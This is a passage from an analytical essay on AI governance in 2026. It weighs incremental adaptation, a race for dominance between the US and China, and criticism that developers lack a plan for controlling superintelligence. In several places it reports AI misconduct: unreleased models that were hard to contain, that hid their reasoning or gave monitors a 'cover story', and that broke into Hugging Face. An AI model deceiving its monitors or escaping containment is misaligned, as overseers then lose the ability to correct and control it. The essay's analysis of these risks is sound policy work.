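The argument also assumes that the public eventually gets to see the most powerful models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release them safely. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff have also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

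OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. It said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed a recent model's training to improve security. The sources were anonymous and outsiders can't inspect the models, but neither company disputed that the strongest systems are hard to make safe.

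Holding back a dangerous model is obviously better than releasing it. OpenAI foresaw something like this in 2025, when it wrote that it might limit a risky model to trusted users, or release the tools and technologies the AI developed instead of the AI itself. But society then learns about the results and little about the system. For instance, the public knows that an unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but that doesn't show how the model behaves when someone tries to restrain it. The next public release is also a bigger jump, because a company that improves its models in ten small steps but releases only the first and the last gives everyone else one large step.

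Even the developer may learn less than it expects. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given the people monitoring them a "cover story". OpenAI could repair its long-running model partly because the model had been so open about what it was doing.

Other faults have been discovered only after they harmed a third party, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Mills counts this among the safety failures caused by unreleased models, so the public had no chance to discover the fault in a weaker version first. Hugging Face suffered the damage, although it had no say in how OpenAI ran its models. More caution inside OpenAI might have helped, since its executives reportedly dismissed internal warnings.

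The companies have not abandoned the method. OpenAI wrote in July that its experience with the long-running model had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". Anthropic was still describing good risk governance as "proportional, iterative, and exportable" in May, and one of its risk reports has a section on the benefits of operating as a frontier company. But on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause limits what outsiders can do with a model but doesn't, on its own, limit what the model might do from inside the company.

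## The case for adapting to AI step by step

Several writers who don't sell AI models also defend incremental adaptation, and they tend to say more than the developers do about how the rest of society should prepare. Some expect decades of gradual change, while others think AI could transform the world within ten years but still advise against heavy rules now.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for adapting to AI step by step is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do so and remained under human control.

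Narayanan and Kapoor separate four things that people often treat as one. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is turning methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations, laws and habits adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in effects. They also think that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, not development, which gives people many chances to intervene.

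Safety limits the adoption of AI where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about fifty uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Epic, a health software company, tried a more complex tool to detect sepsis. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis, so in testing it could partly rely on a diagnosis the doctor had already made.

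Learning from the real world also takes time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through repeated practice too, but this took over two decades because they could not safely practise freely on public roads.

Elsewhere, the pace of adoption depends on how quickly organisations change. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, until owners redesigned whole factories around it. Generative AI may be following a similar path. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used it, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI resembles the slowly changing problems that suited Lindblom's method, however fast the models improve.

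### Resilience and adaptation buffers

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, society's capacity to deal with harm and keep functioning. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who has powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open models. The methods for building AI are widely known and the cost keeps falling, so they expect people to get around such limits, leaving a society that had relied on them very vulnerable.

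Most of the measures they propose, such as incident reporting, early warning systems and whistleblower protection, would help whatever AI turns out to be. But they also favour more competition and open model releases, which they concede could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise pursuing both cautiously for now while improving society's "readiness to change course".

They returned to the subject in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The writer Derek Thompson had accepted their argument about jobs but thought cyber and biological risks might justify governments stopping companies from releasing some products. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that slow diffusion had never been their reason for optimism about misuse. An attacker doesn't have to reorganise a factory before doing harm, so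 the risk depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software large numbers of odd inputs to expose flaws. Fuzzers have been far better than people at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download one. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that fifteen-year-olds were able to bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also think that under-defended schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk from AI. But they estimate that the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting access can gain a few months at most.

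In 2025, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, named the time between a frontier model first showing a dangerous ability and that ability becoming cheap and widely available the "adaptation buffer". She advised using this time to prepare, on the assumption that the ability will spread eventually. In a 2024 paper on societal adaptation, Jamie Bernardi and co-authors sorted the possible preparations into ways to avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. For a cyberattack on a hospital, these might mean limiting early access to the strongest hacking tools, patching the hospital's software, and keeping good backups.

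Whether a buffer is long enough depends on who has to use it. A software company that patches its products every week can do a lot in six months, but a hospital that needs two years to replace old equipment can't. A developer that keeps a dangerous model to itself may lengthen the buffer before the ability spreads, but defenders gain nothing from the extra time unless the developer tells them what to prepare for.

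### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's response to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes six theses. The table gives them roughly as the group understood them.

| Disputed thesis | The group's reply |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI will spread slowly | The most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the most cautious |
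| The outside world strictly limits how fast AI can progress | Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so future AI may also need far less experience |
| Superintelligence is a confused or impossible idea | Ranking Mozart against Einstein is hard, but ranking Mozart against a tree shrew is easy |
| People can control AI without first aligning it with their aims | Control works near human level and buys time, but a far more capable opponent would defeat it |
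| Policymakers can give "speculative" risks low priority | Uncertainty is no reason to act as if a danger were absent, as the early weeks of COVID-19 showed |
| Preparation for distant risks can wait | A danger 25 or 50 years away still deserves some work now |

The fifth thesis is partly the group's own inference. Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment speculative and rejected using probability estimates to set policy, but they didn't explicitly tell governments to ignore that risk.

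The sharpest disagreement was about diffusion. Hospitals still had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but the AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The group also thinks that AI companies, and to a lesser extent governments and armed forces, matter far more than other adopters. AI companies are skilled at using AI and face little regulation, so they can use a new model for research at once.

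Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They declined to answer point by point because they felt the two sides were talking past each other, but they objected to how people use adoption figures, pointing out that access is not the same as use. Almost a year after OpenAI put "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used one on any given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11 per cent the year before.

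These figures weaken the case that medicine has changed quickly, but not the point about AI companies, whose staff use the newest models heavily. On that point, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that even self-improving AI would not become superintelligent, because better technical design can't remove the main obstacles to building and using powerful systems, which lie outside the systems themselves. In a footnote, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if anyone achieved recursive self-improvement.

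The Hugging Face break-in poses a problem for their claim that risks come mainly from deployment, because OpenAI had not released the models involved. They could answer that a company deploys a model as soon as it gives the model tools and a network connection, even for internal use. That seems reasonable, but under this definition there is little of the delay between invention and use that made the theory reassuring.

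*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a later reply, makes the more basic objection that gradual early effects do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. It nevertheless says that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because an abnormal technology makes it even more important not to slow down one's own defences.

### What 2026 added to the dispute

The two camps narrowed their differences in a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if companies develop and deploy it within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. The *AI 2027* camp agreed that AI is a normal technology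 until roughly the point when strong AGI arrives. Both camps expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently.

The economy was still on that path in the spring of 2026. Thompson found that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, explains why such figures don't persuade people who expect rapid change. They argue that electricity also took decades to raise productivity, so we should expect even a technology that later transforms the economy to start slowly. They add that people are taking up AI much faster than they took up earlier technologies, and that an AI able to solve its own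 deployment problems would make the old pattern irrelevant. Ordinary growth figures therefore can't settle the dispute, though they count against predictions of sudden mass unemployment by now.

The forecast about science has done worse. In November 2026 an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, more than two years before the date in the forecast. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a computer can check a proof without waiting for patients, voters or traffic, and most of Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits come from that sort of waiting. But much AI research also takes place inside computers, and the disagreement matters most there.

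Winter and Bullock (2026) write in *Radical Optionality* that by April 2026, engineers at some frontier companies were reporting that current models wrote a significant majority of the code for the next generation. A month later, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. They found the claim misleading, partly because the prompt was many thousands of lines long, but accepted that it added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks almost alone for very long periods.

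Anthropic now develops its systems about twice as fast as it did a year ago. This speedup is much smaller than the explosive growth described in *AI 2027*, and Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted a gradual increase in automated AI research. Still, it is a step towards the one development they said would make them more likely to be wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. People often give to charity willingly, so this doesn't directly test the prediction. But it makes it harder to believe that human persuaders are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be.

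Some economists have also become less patient. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) reports that in July more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now".

### Success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, who later popularised if-then commitments, defended muddling through in 2023 even though he thought that only months might separate roughly human-level AI from something far more capable. In an argument he called "success without dignity", he said that humanity might get through with modest competence and some luck. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 per cent even if the field working on the problem hardly grew.

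In his sketch, training happens to produce human-level systems that do roughly what their supervisors intend. Fairly ordinary precautions help, such as using some AI systems to look for faults in others and testing all of them aggressively. The safe systems greatly outnumber the dangerous ones, and people put them to work on safety research. That work might find a cheap way to keep stronger AI safe, or demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments impose strict monitoring. It might also improve computer security enough to contain very capable AI.

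Karnofsky compared the likely safeguards to a mosquito net full of holes, which may still keep someone from getting malaria. He thought the outcome could easily go either way, so he expected every extra bit of alignment research, security and monitoring to improve the odds, and he did not intend the comparison as a reason to relax.

Karnofsky was optimistic partly because developers at the time used very little reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. He thought that rewarding a model for results over long tasks could teach it to deceive its supervisors. He guessed that training would move toward such rewards, and it has.

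### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock offer the most practical plan of the group. They start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will bring a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to manage their risks and benefits.
3. A technology with major military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
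4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

The second assumption counts against writing detailed rules now, and the fourth counts against doing nothing. Winter and Bullock think governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 the United States passed a law on home audio taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. A regulator could have updated the bill's definition of a covered model much faster than a legislature could pass a new bill.

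The "radical" part is how much they would spend. They argue that governments should accept almost any cost to the taxpayer, even for a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing, as long as it doesn't hold back innovation. Their proposals fall into eight groups:

- duties on developers to publish safety policies and report sensitive details to the government, with independent audits later;
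- federal protection for employees who report serious dangers, even if their company has broken no law;
- secure ways for companies, agencies and allied governments to share information;
- rules that start to apply only under set conditions, and definitions that regulators can update;
- more government testing of models, with a legal basis and better funding for CAISI, the American testing centre;
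- government security standards to protect model weights and research secrets from theft;
- higher pay and faster hiring for technical staff, and perhaps a reserve of outside experts for emergencies;
- no federal override of state laws until Congress has decided what should replace them.

They deliberately left out broader emergency powers, which a government could turn against its opponents or against companies it dislikes. They admit that officials with new tools may be too eager to use them, and would rely on elected politicians to keep watch.

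Winter and Bullock expect most of this preparation to be unnecessary if AI progress levels off. If transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, they accept that preparation may no longer be enough and that governments may need to regulate. They don't give a test for recognising when this is the case, which is a serious gap in a strategy that depends on acting at the right time.

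### What the arguments depend on

| Writers | Warning time | Correctability | Coordination | Reasons to change course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Long for economic effects, but attackers can move sooner | Society can absorb many harms and recover | Many bodies must strengthen their defences, but nobody has to stop AI from spreading | Strong AGI within a decade; recursive self-improvement makes error more likely |
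| Winter and Bullock | Possibly too short to start building capacity after the danger is clear | Bad rules are hard to remove | Voluntary standards may fail when billions of dollars are at stake; allies should share information | A plateau in progress, or imminent danger |
| Karnofsky | Perhaps months between human-level AI and far stronger AI | Flawed safeguards may hold long enough for safe AI to improve them | One convincing demonstration might be enough to bring about monitoring | AI that quickly outgrows its supervisors, forms dangerous aims by default, or favours attack over defence |

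These writers' arguments depend on some conditions they do not state. Narayanan and Kapoor's readiness to change course is useful only if earlier choices still allow it, and nobody can recall an open model after others have copied it. They also need someone outside the companies to notice when AI research is accelerating. They seem to have recognised this by the time of the joint statement, in which both camps warned that rapid progress in secret could be catastrophic.

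Winter and Bullock assume that a well-informed government will act on what it knows. OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed internal warnings, and a government could do the same. Rivalry between states is another difficulty. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies today would lower the overall risk, because authoritarian states would carry on. But those states would also carry on when Winter and Bullock think regulation has become necessary, and most of their measures would do little to change that.

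Karnofsky's account depends on what the leading companies do with their first safe and capable systems. The companies could assign most of these systems to safety research or use them to build the next model sooner. He recognised that safety and capabilities research would both speed up, and hoped that one decisive safety result would be enough.

### Preparing or simply waiting

Two governments may both decline to regulate AI and have laws that look identical, but one could do more right away if it changed its mind. If it had used the time well, it would already have technical staff, access to the models, reliable reports from developers and the legal power to act.

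By that standard, the American federal government has mostly waited. The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule was the kind of measure Winter and Bullock want. They estimated that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months, and the companies did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked Biden's order. As of April, CAISI had roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's funding. In May the Knight First Amendment Institute essay called the government's record on resilience "underwhelming", noting the lack of concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing.

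The voluntary review scheme of June 2026 was a small step towards capacity. Trump's campaign against state laws goes against Winter and Bullock's advice, because he has tried to remove those laws before putting a federal standard in their place. The FRONTIER Act would give Washington much of what it lacks, but it has stalled in the House.

Other governments have built parts of what they would need. Britain has the expertise but not the legal power to act. The European Union has that power, but it has struggled to hire experts to advise it on when to use it, and most frontier companies are in the United States. New laws in American states will bring in some information, though Winter and Bullock doubt that states can handle the most sensitive kind securely.

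## The view that the record shows a race for dominance

The American government did little to prepare for regulating AI, but it planned openly to lead in it. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), three senior officials wrote that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and called their plan a "roadmap to victory". Those who read the record since 2023 as a race can cite stated aims like these rather than infer a purpose from events.

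On this reading, governments and developers have had a clear goal, which is to lead, and have taken only the small safety steps that are compatible with it. A company in a race can sign a pledge that carries no penalty or accept a safety test that takes two weeks, but it will not keep a promise to stop while a rival carries on. The record would then look like patient adjustment, because only the measures that barely slow developers down would remain. People who sincerely believe that the world will be safer if their side leads have a good reason to race, so this reading does not require bad faith.

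### Telling a race from muddling through

The two readings differ most clearly on what happens when safety conflicts with staying ahead. A racing company will spend money on safety but won't let a rival pass it. A company that is muddling through in Lindblom's sense has no fixed ranking of the two, so it should sometimes accept a weaker competitive position when experience shows it needs to. That difference leads to five pairs of predictions.

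| Subject | If they are racing | If they are muddling through |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goals | Leaders name being first as the aim | Leaders name particular problems and leave the final goal open |
| Timing of rule changes | Rules loosen when they are about to bite or when a rival gets close | Rules tighten or loosen after people see their effects |
| Exports | The leader denies its rival key supplies, even at the cost of sales | Controls change in small steps as officials learn what gets through |
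| Response to incidents | The developer repairs the fault and keeps up its pace | The developer repairs the fault and slows down until it understands the cause |
| Paying for safety | Leaders pay in money but not in time | Leaders also pay in time when the evidence calls for it |

### What American officials wanted

The action plan's three parts cover faster innovation, more data centres and power, and diplomacy to spread American AI abroad. To speed up innovation, the White House told agencies to find and remove rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI, and to consider a state's AI rules when deciding whether to fund its projects. In a quotation at the front of the plan, President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

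The administration had taken this position from the start. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said that the United States is the leader in AI and "our administration plans to keep it that way". He promised that companies would build the most powerful systems in America, with American chips. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his warning that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

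The plan does include safety measures. The White House wanted CAISI, the federal testing centre, to check whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. It also wanted federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and it wanted this rule enforced rather than left to voluntary promises. But it justified the model tests partly by the race, reasoning that dangers in American models show what foreign adversaries will soon have. It named no danger that would lead the government to slow development.

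People who talk about winning the AI race can also disagree about what winning means. *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, an essay Leicht published the day the plan came out, describes three competing aims. Officials who expect AI to decide wars want to keep it from rivals. Those who see it as something like oil want to sell as much of it as possible. A third group would use access to AI to win allies. Leicht thought factions in Washington were still fighting over these aims from one decision to the next, and that China had not settled the question either.

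### Anthropic's argument for a lead

Some companies also want their country to lead. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. To do so, they would have to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese developers from training models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. In the paper's bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Chinese Communist Party uses them for repression and cyberattacks.

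Anthropic presents this lead as a safety measure as well as a source of power. It argues that if the two countries were nearly level, companies would rush their releases and governments would hesitate to regulate. A long lead, it says, would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules and a stronger position in safety talks with China. Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors, but some of its evidence comes from others. When CAISI used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

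The argument works only if the leader uses some of its lead to be cautious. Anthropic's policy suggests it would do so, since the company promises to delay a highly capable model while it has a significant lead. But a national lead over China does not reduce the rivalry between American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which could be two years ahead of every Chinese developer and still rush because of one another.

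### China's Five-Year Plan

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, runs to 2030. Its planners aim for a "dominant position" in technology, according to the English translation on the website of WKO, Austria's chamber of commerce. They want high-performance AI chips and studies of very large computing clusters. Their "AI+" programme would bring AI into work such as crop breeding, medical diagnosis and disaster relief. In *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a DigiChina forum of specialists, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one, and found its competitive language strikingly similar to that of the American plan. According to the defence publisher Janes, the plan also gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous weapons.

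The planners said much less about artificial general intelligence. They support "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but the writer Johanna Costigan told the forum that the government's 2026 work report left it out. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". According to the German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push*, Beijing is prioritizing wide practical use over an exclusive focus on the frontier. Chinese leaders are clearly competing with the United States, but they seem to care more about using AI widely and not depending on foreign suppliers than about being first to build the strongest model.

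The plan aims at winning, but it also leaves room for regulation by trial and correction, which is close to muddling through. It provides for "trigger-based regulation" of new industries. The law professor Angela Zhang explained to the forum that under this approach, regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly when a concrete risk appears. She thought China had taken a similar approach to generative AI, and warned that it can produce sharp swings in policy.

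### Chip exports as evidence of motive

Chip policy is a good test of motive because a government that refuses to sell chips gives up a lot of money. In the action plan, the White House treated denying adversaries advanced chips as a matter of national security. It proposed checking chips' locations through built-in features, controlling more of the parts in chipmaking machines, and using tariffs to make allies go along.

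Trump then did nearly the reverse. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. The Chinese government made its companies ask permission to buy the chips. Graylin's spring 2026 essay *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that Nvidia had not yet sold a single H200 in China. If both governments had been racing to build the strongest model, the US would have refused to sell the chips and China would have bought as many as it could.

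Someone who sees the contest as a fight for market share can defend the American decision to sell the H200, and Beijing's reluctance makes sense for a government that wants its own chip industry. But if refusing to sell and agreeing to sell both count as racing, chip policy can't be evidence for a race. People who hold this view need to say beforehand what the prize is. Most commonly, they take it to be the most capable AI, and the H200 decision is evidence against that version of the view.

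Washington has also been slow to close an obvious gap in American law, which restricts the sale of advanced chips to China but not their remote use by Chinese companies. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close the gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

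### The money

Capital spending fits a race much better. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. They planned to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, roughly 80 per cent more. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that five large technology companies together could spend as much as $828 billion this year.

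Their commitments extend much further into the future. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, describes Bloomberg's October count of future spending by those four companies and Oracle. About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have yet to begin, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. The total somewhat overstates AI spending because it includes things like content deals. Alphabet's share is above $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier. The spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash, including on investment, than their businesses bring in.

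Lindblom's policymaker avoids lasting mistakes because no step is final. A company can sublet a data centre or use its chips for something else, but it can't easily recover the money if it decides that AI should advance more slowly. Long leases also affect later decisions, because a company that owes rent for decades needs the income from new models, and every new lease makes a halt more expensive. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause, but the largest technology companies have been doing more or less the opposite by taking on such commitments.

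Spending on this scale doesn't prove that companies are racing, because they also have paying customers to serve. Amodei attributed the rising cost of models to demand for smarter ones. A company with a popular product and no rivals would build data centres too, though it would have less reason to build them so fast that it ran short of cash.

The competitor clauses in the safety frameworks are also hard to explain as muddling through, because a developer learns nothing about its own safeguards from a rival's recklessness. For some kinds of misuse, a developer can reasonably defend these clauses by arguing that its own model would add little to the danger, since a criminal needs only one helpful model. This defence is much less convincing for a model that might escape its developer's control, because each such model is a separate danger.

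### What does not fit a race

California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier models in 2025 and 2026, while the models were getting more capable and the federal government wanted fewer rules. None of these states is trying to build a model before China does, so their laws show that some governments are outside the race. The laws are little evidence of whether the federal government, which tried to block such laws, is in it.

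AI companies' requests for regulation count against a race between nations more than against a race between companies. OpenAI has proposed a national framework, and Anthropic has circulated a bill of its own. A company that badly wants to beat its American rivals could support a rule that binds them all equally, because it would not lose its place among them. But such a rule might make them all lose some ground to China.

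The halts are harder to reconcile with a race for dominance. OpenAI suspended access to its long-running model, and Anthropic delayed Mythos and later paused the general release of new advanced models. These decisions cost money. But a company that stops selling its newest models while it continues training them may not lose its technical lead, so a racing company could make the same choice. A halt in training would be much stronger evidence against a race. Anthropic did delay training one recent model, though outsiders don't know for how long.

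### Whether there is anything to win

Some analysts doubt that there is a race in the usual sense, because nobody can point to a finish line. Graylin, who spent decades building technology businesses in China, expects AI to keep developing, with no single threshold that gives permanent power to whoever crosses it. He notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He also estimates that the gap between American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, even though Washington tightened its chip controls over the same period. Anthropic thinks the gap is at least several months and says it is that small because the controls have loopholes, but it agrees that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

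Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, doubts that superintelligence would give its first owner complete domination. Quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he argues that Chinese developers would follow closely, so an American lead would have to be decisive at once to matter. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy article, thinks the importance of being first depends on the kind of conflict. It mattered enormously who built the atomic bomb first in the Second World War, but coming second or third mattered much less during the Cold War.

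The best reply to the doubters is that a short lead is worth more when progress is fast. If AI development doubles in speed, as it recently has at Anthropic, a rival three months behind is as far behind in ability as one six months behind used to be. If AI systems take over most AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large lead in ability, but nobody knows whether it would be decisive.

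These doubts are about whether racing is wise. People can race for a prize that doesn't exist if they believe in it or fear that their rivals do. If Graylin is right, American leaders may well be racing for the wrong thing.

### How the two readings score

| Subject | What happened | Better fit |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goals | Washington and Anthropic want a lead over China; Beijing stresses wide use and self-reliance; American states and the EU deal with particular risks | Racing for Washington, muddling for the states and the EU |
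| Timing of rule changes | Trump revoked the 2023 order before anyone could see its full effects; developers added competitor clauses as thresholds came closer; the EU delayed duties because standards were late | Racing for Washington and the developers, muddling for the EU |
| Exports | Washington allowed chip sales to China, and Beijing restricted the purchases | Neither |
| Response to incidents | OpenAI paused and repaired one model, though its executives reportedly dismissed warnings about others; the White House accord gained a clause on hacking | Muddling, with serious exceptions |
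| Paying for safety | Spending on computing power reached record levels; Anthropic delayed some models and paused general releases | Racing, though less clearly since late 2026 |

The two readings can't both explain the same decision, because a company can't both protect its position whatever happens and give it up when the evidence shows it should. Across the whole record, though, they describe different kinds of decisions and different actors. The wish to lead seems to determine how fast developers move and how much they invest, and Washington mostly encourages them. Safety teams and some regulators do learn from mistakes and have improved tests, monitoring and reporting, but their corrections have rarely changed the pace of development.

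Anthropic's pause is the main exception so far, and it will soon test both readings. If the company keeps to the pause after a competitor releases a stronger model, it will have done something a racing company would not do. If it resumes mainly because of that release, its caution will have lasted only while it was not falling behind its rivals.

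## The charge that nobody has a plan

Critics say that no leading developer has explained how it would keep control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, whether it got there by racing or by careful adjustment. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, says that the industry expects to figure out control "on the fly" and so has "no remotely adequate plan".

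Anyone can check what the companies have published. But a missing plan matters only if companies need one. The critics argue separately that they do, because AI progress would end badly even if it were smooth and the early safeguards mostly worked.

### What the companies have published

The most systematic check is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven outside reviewers graded the companies in six areas. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026.

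The indicator for "existential safety strategy" is demanding, and advice to governments doesn't count towards it. A company should have a technical agenda that is highly likely to solve alignment (making an AI system's aims match its developers' intentions) and control. It should be able to show that it would detect a misaligned system and stop it from escaping. It should state clear criteria for halting, and plan its defences against hostile states before it builds anything critically dangerous. It should also explain how it would govern such systems, prevent insiders from using them to seize political power, and share the benefits if AI caused mass unemployment.

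The institute also asked the companies whether they had a plan to keep AGI "controllable, safe and beneficial".

| Company | Public strategy, according to the index | Company's own answer | Existential safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No explicit strategy, but regular research and planning | Yes, internal | D+ |
| OpenAI | No explicit strategy, but regular research and planning | Yes, public | D+ |
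| Google DeepMind | No explicit strategy, but regular research and planning | No answer shown | D |
| Meta | None, but has begun to engage with the subject | Yes, public | F |
| Z.ai | None | Yes, internal | F |
| xAI | None; early efforts with no sign of follow-up | No survey response | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | None | No survey response | F |

None of the nine had published a quantitative safety plan, which would put a limit on the probability that control or alignment fails.

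Besides strategy, the grades cover how companies monitor AI used internally, what safety research they publish and how they support outside researchers. The three leaders scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The institute counted 46 relevant publications from Anthropic since 2023, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI, compared with 9 from Meta and none from xAI. The best grade has barely changed since the previous edition, in winter 2025, when no company scored above a D in this area, according to The Independent.

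Some reviewers thought the research had the wrong goal. Amodei wrote in 2025 that he wanted tools by 2027 that could examine a model's internal workings and "reliably detect most model problems". One reviewer objected that "detection is not prevention", and that finding most problems would still leave some undetected.

The institute is not a neutral judge. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed world leaders' calls at the United Nations to rein in the superintelligence race and pressed them for practical solutions. One indicator in another area of the index is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers have significant concerns about advanced AI, and reports Mistral's complaint that the method penalises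 open models. These are good reasons to treat the grades with caution, but they cast less doubt on the index's findings about whether a document exists.

OpenAI answered the survey by linking to its page on safety and alignment, but the institute's researchers read that page and found no explicit strategy. Both positions are reasonable, since they differ over what counts as a plan. On the page, OpenAI sets out principles for deciding what to do next but deliberately describes no end state.

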